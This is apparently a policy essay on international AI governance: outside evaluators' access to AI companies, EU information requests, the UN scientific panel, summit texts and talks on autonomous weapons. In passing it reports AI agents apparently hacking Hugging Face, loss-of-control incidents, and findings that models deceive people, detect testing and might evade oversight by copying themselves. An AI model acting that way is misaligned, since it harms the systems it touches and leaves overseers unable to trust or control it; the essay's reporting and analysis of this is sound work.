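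OpenAI's technical report dates the incident at Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 26 August OpenAI published its account, and METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, published another. METR's list of publications shows that its president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September.

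The public waited 41 days after Hugging Face's announcement for an independent account. This is quick for an accident inquiry, but the investigators worked under tight limits. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

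OpenAI redacted METR and Redwood's outside report before publication. The two groups also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they told readers that some of their choices reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

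Another disclosure that year concerned an Australian government website. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists it, without dates, among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. Three dates would show how well disclosure worked there: when the incident happened, when the Australian government was notified, and when members of parliament could question someone about it. Between the first two dates, the government depended on someone else to tell it what had happened to its own website. The government, rather than the company, would be responsible for any further delay before a hearing.

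Court cases may reveal more information. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The state still has to prove this, but if the allegation is even roughly right, outsiders probably learned far more about the Hugging Face incident than about most of the others.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reason to fear leaks, with trillion-dollar valuations at stake. An evaluator who has studied one company's training methods could pass them to a rival, even unintentionally. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

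Every outsider with access is also a new target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information even among its own staff. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and that others had probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a less careful evaluator might have lost sensitive information.

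If an evaluator finds a way past a model's safeguards, publishing the exact method helps attackers until the company fixes the fault. In September, OpenAI proposed principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay for this purpose seems hard to object to. People may also speak more frankly to an investigator who won't quote them.

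These arguments justify withholding particular details for a time, but not letting a company decide what an evaluator concludes. Secret details and evaluators' findings overlap more in AI than they did in nuclear testing. Seismologists could discuss how the ground shook without revealing how anyone had designed a bomb. But a company's training method may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why its model misbehaved, so withholding the method may also mean withholding the finding.

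The overlap gives companies leverage even when they don't use it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's worry about deterring other companies suggests she is right.

### System cards and government testing

A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Anyone can read one, so a diplomat from a country with no AI institute gets the same information from it as an American official. System cards help foreign negotiators ask better questions, but because the company chooses the tests, writes the text and decides what to leave out, they do little to help negotiators check the answers.

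Government institutes can run their own tests on models. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes publish some results and can pass others privately to their governments. Because the agreements are voluntary, an institute that embarrassed a company might have more trouble getting access to its next model.

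A company may give one government access to a model without giving it to that government's allies. In May 2026 the British institute was the only one to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without waiting for a demand. British negotiators could therefore know things about an American model that their European counterparts did not, and other governments had to rely on Britain to share them.

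### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, such as control over findings and protection from retaliation.

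Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position seemed to soften within days, and later that month it announced its terms for METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The research laboratory Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

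| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |
| **Access** | Office space and systems roughly like those of the company's risk assessors | Narrow, though Anthropic may widen it | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only |
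| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | An investigation of one chapter | OpenAI approves the staff and any request for more access |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Anthropic must approve | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models |

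METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other assessors, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months at the company, but OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or trade secrets. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

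Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, thinks OpenAI decides too much of what assessors examine for the investigation to be truly independent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but finds that it does not meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's verdict seems fairer, although the White House accord may have put some pressure on OpenAI.

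Outside evaluators can also have business ties to the AI companies that hire them. The first evaluator Anthropic has named is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The researchers' letter had argued against evaluators that have other significant business with the companies they assess.

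Foreign negotiators learn only what the evaluators publish. Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its agreement doesn't provide for sharing a copy with any government. It can't publish results on internal models, so delegates trying to write rules for the next generation of AI will read about models already on sale. Most of the evaluators are American or British, so a Chinese official might treat their reports much as Fedorov treated the American earthquake figures, particularly if the passages that would settle an argument are blacked out.

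### The EU's information requests

The European Union can demand information by law. The Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. Another, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, asked about that data and copyright. AWP names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

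A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Inadequate safety measures can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and that it is building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models. In May, the Commission still depended on offers of access.

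The companies' replies go to officials, who have to protect trade secrets. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission draws on the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel could give outside scientists a way to influence decisions, but they would need to see the replies, or at least good summaries, to judge the companies' claims.

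European officials will gain most in international talks. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. If those requests included the safety questions, the Commission could compare American and Chinese developers using answers that both were legally required to give. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can easily do this. A delegate from Kenya or Brazil would learn only what the Commission decided to publish or share.

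## What official scientific panels on AI have achieved

Delegates who can't see what AI companies tell the European Commission can still read the assessments that governments have asked scientists to write. The two main ones on AI are the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN Panel. Governments trust such reports more readily when they help shape them, but their involvement also lets them soften findings they dislike. Oweke thinks such bodies lose their authority if governments have too much or too little influence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control than either AI assessment does, and it has more than thirty years of results to judge.

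### How governments control the climate panel

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports without pay from the IPCC.

Governments set the questions for each IPCC report by agreeing its outline. They sometimes ask for a particular study, as when the countries that had just negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015 invited the IPCC to examine warming of 1.5°C. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors. The authors assess published research and send their drafts to outside experts, and later to governments, for comment.

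Finally, delegates meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Every government must accept every sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their evidence. Governments accept the much longer underlying chapters without editing them.

Delegates do use this power. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker wording, and delegates argued at length over one adjective before agreeing that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate. In 2014, they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary because some feared rivals would use them in the coming treaty talks. The figures stayed in the longer report, where few ministers would see them.

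In return, a government that has approved a sentence can't easily claim later that the science is wrong, though it can still ignore the science. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

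The procedure is also slow. According to Oweke, a full cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. On that schedule, a report begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would come out in 2028 or 2029. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding.

### Two assessments that governments don't edit

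The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where, according to the UK government, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as chair, and its AI Safety Institute (AISI) coordinated the work, according to AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and a full report before the Paris summit of February 2025.

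More than 100 experts worked on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel (Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026)). The panel comments on drafts but can't block any of the text. The British government said that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content of the first edition. Governments don't have to endorse the report, and the United States withheld its support from the second edition.

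The UN Panel originated in the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024. Talks on the Panel's design started in January 2025 and had reached a fifth reading of the draft by May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Negotiators disagreed about, among other things, how independent the Panel should be from governments. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls that they wanted a say in who sat on the Panel and a modest way for governments to guide its administration. Richer countries opposed giving governments any such way to guide it.

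Both sides of the debate over whether governments should guide the UN's scientific panel on AI had plausible concerns. Most leading AI researchers work in a few rich countries, so a panel with no link to governments could easily have overlooked other countries. But government guidance could have led the panel to spend its time negotiating minor wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it.

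The United Nations text changed during the talks. In a June 2025 draft, the clause creating the Panel did not mention where its members should come from. The next version added "balanced geographic representation" and "evidence-based" assessments. Those additions fit the two sides' concerns, but the drafts don't show who asked for them.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Developing countries obtained geographical balance in the Panel's membership, "due consideration" for government nominees, and meetings up to twice a year at which the Assembly can give the Panel's co-chairs its views. Richer countries obtained a panel whose reports don't need government approval. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days, and limited both bodies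 to civilian uses of AI, so the Panel can't assess autonomous weapons.

The European Union praised the Panel's scientific independence after the adoption. The developing countries' spokesman said nobody should mistake their flexibility for giving up their priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
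|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |
| **Who appoints** | Governments and observers nominate; an elected bureau chooses the authors | Britain chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
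| **Who approves** | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and the writers | The Panel, by broad consensus |
| **Frequency** | Every six to seven years, with special reports in between | Roughly every year | Every year, with shorter briefs |
| **Policy advice** | Sets out options without recommending any | None | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| **Conflict rules** | Authors disclose interests in confidence to a standing committee | Britain says industry and governments had no influence on the content | Members must disclose interests, but nobody has published the declarations |

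### The vote on the UN Panel's members

The United States allowed the resolution to pass in August 2025, but it requested a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the 40 experts in February 2026. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, which is fairly common in the Assembly.

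The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" by the UN. The United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members was not transparent, according to Inquirer. The complaint about transparency deserved a better answer than it got, since three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the Secretary-General put forward exactly 40 names. The objection to authoritarian influence is weaker, since the Panel can't make rules and has two American members and two Chinese members.

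The vote showed a drawback of the Panel's design. The United States government, which is best placed to act on the Panel's findings, had rejected the Panel before it wrote anything. According to the Panel's figures, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States.

### The report of 1 July 2026

The Panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months, after meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The United Nations published the report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the Panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National.

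Official scientific panels have reported several blunt findings. AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that the companies choose to share, so the public has to rely on the companies' goodwill. AI models sometimes deceive people and can often detect when they are being tested. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

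The Panel also found that a country can have plenty of access to AI but no influence over how companies build it. For example, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and a government without its own testers may not notice. The Panel counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary promises, and found little evidence about which work.

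*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Panel's report is less neutral when it calls a permanent UN platform for talks between governments, companies and scientists "one promising option", after describing the AI summits and similar meetings as partial and ad hoc. The Panel may be right, but an American official who already suspects the UN of overreach is unlikely to see this as a scientific finding.

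Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel smoothed over disagreements, though its mandate was to record them. They want the Panel to state how confident it is in each claim, as the IPCC does when it reserves "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. This is a good suggestion that the Panel could adopt without involving governments. Their complaint that the report puts catastrophic risk ahead of present harms is less convincing. The Panel may have given catastrophic risk more prominence than they would like, but it also wrote at length about deepfakes, child safety, surveillance and languages in which AI performs poorly.

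Diplomats may also give too much weight to the agreement between the UN report and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, which cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma. The Panel's 40 members, from 37 countries, endorsed those claims, which lends them some support, but much less than a second investigation reaching the same result would.

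### Access and agendas

Both groups have gained access to governments. Bengio's team presented its findings at the summits in Seoul and Paris, and the resolution entitles the UN Panel to present its report at each Global Dialogue. But governments also hear from industry. In June 2026, G7 leaders had a working lunch with technology executives at Évian, France.

It is harder to show that the experts set the agenda. The first Global Dialogue discussed the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Resolution 79/325 had listed all of these subjects more than five months before the Panel had any members. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion in which some participants thought the Panel's report had nonetheless moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. The report may plausibly have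 changed the emphasis, but the resolution had already listed safety first.

The Bletchley summit created the Safety Report, so the report could not have shaped the summit's agenda. Safety researchers had influenced the meeting through other channels, including the British government's own advisers.

### What the summit texts kept

The summit texts followed the growing evidence for about six months and then moved away from it. If the assessments were influencing what governments wrote, the texts should have kept following the evidence.

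| Summit | Latest assessment | Main points of the text | Absent from the text | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | None | Possible catastrophic harm, misuse in cyberattacks and biology, problems of control | Any limit on AI models | Nobody: all 28 countries and the EU signed |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Interim Safety Report | Evasion of human oversight, help with chemical or biological weapons, a promise to work on risk thresholds | The thresholds themselves | China |
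| **Paris, February 2025** | First full Safety Report | Access, jobs, energy use, trustworthy AI | Risk thresholds, loss of control | United States, Britain |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Second Safety Report | Shared resources, skills, economic growth, voluntary security measures | Unreliable testing, biological misuse | None of the leading AI powers |

The ministers' statement from Seoul comes closest to the experts' concerns. It described AI systems that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The interim Safety Report had discussed similar dangers, though it also said experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. But Bengio's team had published it only days before the summit, when officials must already have been working on their text, so it probably gave ministers support for wording they had largely settled.

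Expert influence at the Seoul summit was clearer in the commitments companies made. Sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Researchers at METR had worked out this approach in 2023, and Anthropic adopted a version of it that September. The idea reached the summit eight months later without going through an official panel.

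The ministers in Seoul had also said they would develop proposals for risk thresholds in time for Paris. The Paris statement contained none, even though the first full Safety Report, published less than two weeks earlier, had more evidence than the interim version that AI could help people make biological weapons. Political changes explain this much better than anything the scientists did. Donald Trump had just returned to office, and France wanted to attract investment in AI.

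The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris for different reasons. The United States was hostile to regulation, as Vance's speech there had shown. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. A text closer to the Safety Report might have persuaded Britain to sign, but the United States would very likely still have refused.

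India solved the problem of refusals by asking for very little in the New Delhi declaration, which more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed, including the United States, Britain and China. Its passage on security favoured voluntary, industry-led measures. The American delegate told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but he evidently did not consider the declaration a form of it.

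### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers came to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts the number of countries at more than 170. Many governments were joining a major discussion on AI governance for the first time. The Panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken no part in the main ones before. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

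The meeting's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the summary, so no state negotiated it or has to follow it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's four areas of emerging agreement: AI has great promise if governments weigh its risks; divides in computing power, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

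Two of the Panel's ideas seem to have reached this text. The chairs wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", which closely matches a heading in the Panel's report. They also called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", much as the Panel had called a UN platform promising. In the four areas, they did not mention deceptive models, companies that test their own products, or the lack of reliable methods of control. They referred to divides only in general terms, without mentioning the concentration of AI in two countries.

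Governments kept the advice that matched what they already wanted. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first (Tanner and colleagues). The Panel may have supplied a good phrase for something developing countries had demanded for years. This fits the view that governments' interests determine which advice counts, at least for the summary.

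The language on human rights also became weaker. Panellists at the Dialogue wanted AI systems to respect rights through "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines", according to eTrade for all, but the chairs' list requires people to "consider" rights throughout the life of a system. Chairs summarising the views of 163 delegations tend to choose wording that nobody objects to.

### Effects on national rules

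The best evidence that an assessment changed what governments do comes from domestic law. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and guide how officials there track problems. They also said that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, draw on the Safety Report.

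Both claims are promising but need checking. The participants spoke anonymously, and a Chinese official could have found similar categories in many other documents. California legislators already wanted a law before the first full Safety Report came out, having passed a stricter bill in 2024 that the governor vetoed. The report may have affected how they defined an incident, which concerns the law's methods more than its goals. The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of its chair, Yoshua Bengio. He led one of the groups that drafted the European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI developers, and officials may have listened to him there because of his reputation.

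In June 2026, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. This was the most drastic government action of the year, and neither assessment visibly influenced it. Tucker and colleagues cite the order as an example of the discretionary intervention they fear. Whatever its merits, it shows that a powerful state's officials can decide to stop a model and do so within days, without a shared scientific report.

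### The network of safety institutes

Governments also cooperate through the institutes that test AI models for them. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their work on AI safety science, and a formal network was launched in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

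The members have run at least three joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 model, partly to find out why laboratories get different results from seemingly identical tests. In the second, published in June 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that AI systems used to grade the answers still needed human checks. The third, a month later, covered AI agents that might leak private data, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks.

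This is useful work that few other bodies could do. A Kenyan official learned of a weakness in Swahili that an American company had little commercial reason to look for. The UN Panel later reported the same weakness in less common languages from separate research, so diplomats have two independent sources for this finding. However, anyone could download the Llama model and the two models in the language exercise, so the testers didn't need a company's permission. The network has not gained joint access to the most advanced unreleased models, which companies show to one government at a time.

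In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year. The new name describes a method but not its purpose. The change may have been needed to keep the United States involved, and if so it was probably worthwhile, because the technical work continued. Haas would call this institutionalisation, because the experts have posts, budgets and shared procedures that outlasted the politics of the Bletchley summit.

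Their place in government is less secure than that suggests. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the scheme and gave the American testing centre's parent body only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme will connect with the centre's own tests.

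The founding members did not include India or China, which has its own safety association. Kenya was the only African founder, and there were none from Latin America. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, and 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues' participants noted that the new organization had no Western members and few African ones. If each side builds its own testing group, Chinese and American negotiators will find it equally easy to dismiss the other side's results.

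### Shared facts without commitments

The argument that these bodies have created a common factual basis rests mostly on who now accepts the same account. The UN Panel's members include Chinese, American and Russian experts. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Bengio on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and a centre at Fudan University praised the report's high degree of scientific consensus. The European Union told the Geneva meeting that governments need a credible and independent scientific baseline. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, the co-chairs described their report as such a baseline for every government, whether or not its country develops AI.

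The UN Panel reached a consensus on AI in three months, which is a real achievement. In 1959, American and Soviet scientists couldn't agree on an easier subject, how many earthquakes happen in a year. But the Panel's members agreed as individuals, and their report expressly does not represent the views of any government, so a government can disregard it without contradicting itself. So far, governments have access to the Panel's findings but have not agreed on them.

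Experts have gained access, but every text from the summits and the Dialogue is voluntary, and governments' one promise to develop thresholds lapsed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, did open a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but the treaty's drafters had started work before either assessment existed.

The IPCC's early years offer a rough comparison. The IPCC finished its first report in 1990, and governments signed a framework treaty on climate change in 1992. More than two years after the interim Safety Report, there is no sign of a comparable treaty on the dangers of advanced AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the IPCC's success, because the 1992 treaty set no binding emissions cuts for any country. The UN Panel is also less than a year old, so it is too early to fault it for the lack of a treaty.

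Giving governments line-by-line approval of the Panel's reports would probably not help. A government that opposes the Panel's existence could use a veto to delay the reports or remove their substance, and a year's delay matters far more in AI than in climate science. Letting governments ask more of the questions would be a better way to give them some ownership. The Panel has said that it is ready to take on tasks that member states set. If a group of states asked it whether outsiders can verify a company's safety tests, the Panel could answer without diplomats editing the text, and those states would find it awkward to ignore the answer.

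### What the second Dialogue could show

The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The Dialogue's chairs have a harder task than their predecessors in Geneva because Resolution 79/325 requires them to consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This would be the first text from the Dialogue that states have negotiated. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed using the months between the two meetings to consolidate points of agreement and prepare more structured contributions.

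A text that repeats the need for capacity and cooperation would be weak evidence of the Panel's influence, because governments wanted both before the Panel existed. An agreement that someone other than the developer should test the most advanced models would be much better evidence, because the Panel has said clearly that such testing is missing and governments did not put safety first in 2026. The UN published successive drafts of resolution 79/325. If the chairs do the same with the common understandings, researchers could see whether a clause on testing appeared before or after the Panel's next report, and which states tried to remove it.

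The level of American participation will also matter. Most participants whom Tanner and colleagues heard agreed that any international forum would make more progress with the United States involved. A delegation that negotiates over the text, even to weaken it, would treat the Panel's findings as something it has to answer, whereas a junior official with a prepared speech would not.

The resolution schedules no Dialogue after the New York meeting, although the Panel's members serve until February 2029. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027. If it lets the Dialogue lapse, the Panel could have no Dialogue to write for in its final year.

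## How campaigns and private talks reach negotiators

Experts who want rules on autonomous weapons, which the UN Panel can't assess, started a public campaign long before the Panel existed. Other experts meet foreign colleagues in private and hope that their governments will listen. People inside AI companies can often speak to governments directly. The same four outcomes apply to all three groups: access, agenda-setting, adopted text and changed state behaviour.

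### The campaign against autonomous weapons

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The weapon picks its target by comparing sensor readings with a description it received in advance. A drone whose remote pilot chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

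Scientists raised the subject of autonomous weapons before diplomats did. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, a law professor who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asked states to suspend work on such weapons. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

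The diplomats took up the topic within seven months of the campaign's launch, which is good evidence of agenda-setting. But the Pentagon had already addressed it in a November 2012 directive that required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Diplomats also gave the experts access. At the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, Sharkey argued for a ban, while Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. A government that did not want a ban could therefore cite a respected roboticist from the start.

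Thousands of AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015 by signing an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories included Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that if one major power developed these weapons, others would follow, and that because the parts were cheap, the weapons would soon reach terrorists and dictators. The letter gave the campaign technical authority, but it can't have put the subject on the agenda in Geneva, where talks had begun more than a year earlier.

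In 2016 states replaced the informal meetings with a formal "group of governmental experts", most of whose members are diplomats and officials. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting in 2013, offers a test of outside experts' influence on the group's texts. A 2025 draft from the Geneva group's chair refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" matches the campaigners' phrase, but "appropriate" and "judgement" match a Pentagon policy adopted before the campaign began. Both the outside experts and the strongest state evidently influenced the text.

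### The review conference of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the Geneva group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year.

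The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the review they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules.

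In talks that ended early on Saturday 21 November, delegates gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The timetable is much closer to what the campaigners wanted than to the American proposal, but the mandate does not commit any country to a treaty.

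Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the campaigners called it "watered-down". Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Both descriptions of the mandate are defensible, because states had never before agreed to produce an instrument on these weapons, but the one they produce after two years of work could still change nothing.

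### Why no treaty followed

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats quoted by the Greek site InfoCom (2026). The disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states follow existing rules.

About 100 states wanted binding rules and could have written them in another forum, so the need for consensus doesn't fully explain the lack of a treaty. Countries tired of waiting for consensus on landmines took the subject out of the UN process and agreed a ban in 1997. The United States never ratified it but gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles. A treaty made by willing states can therefore influence an unwilling one, though the treaty may not hold under pressure. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia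 announced they were leaving the landmine ban.

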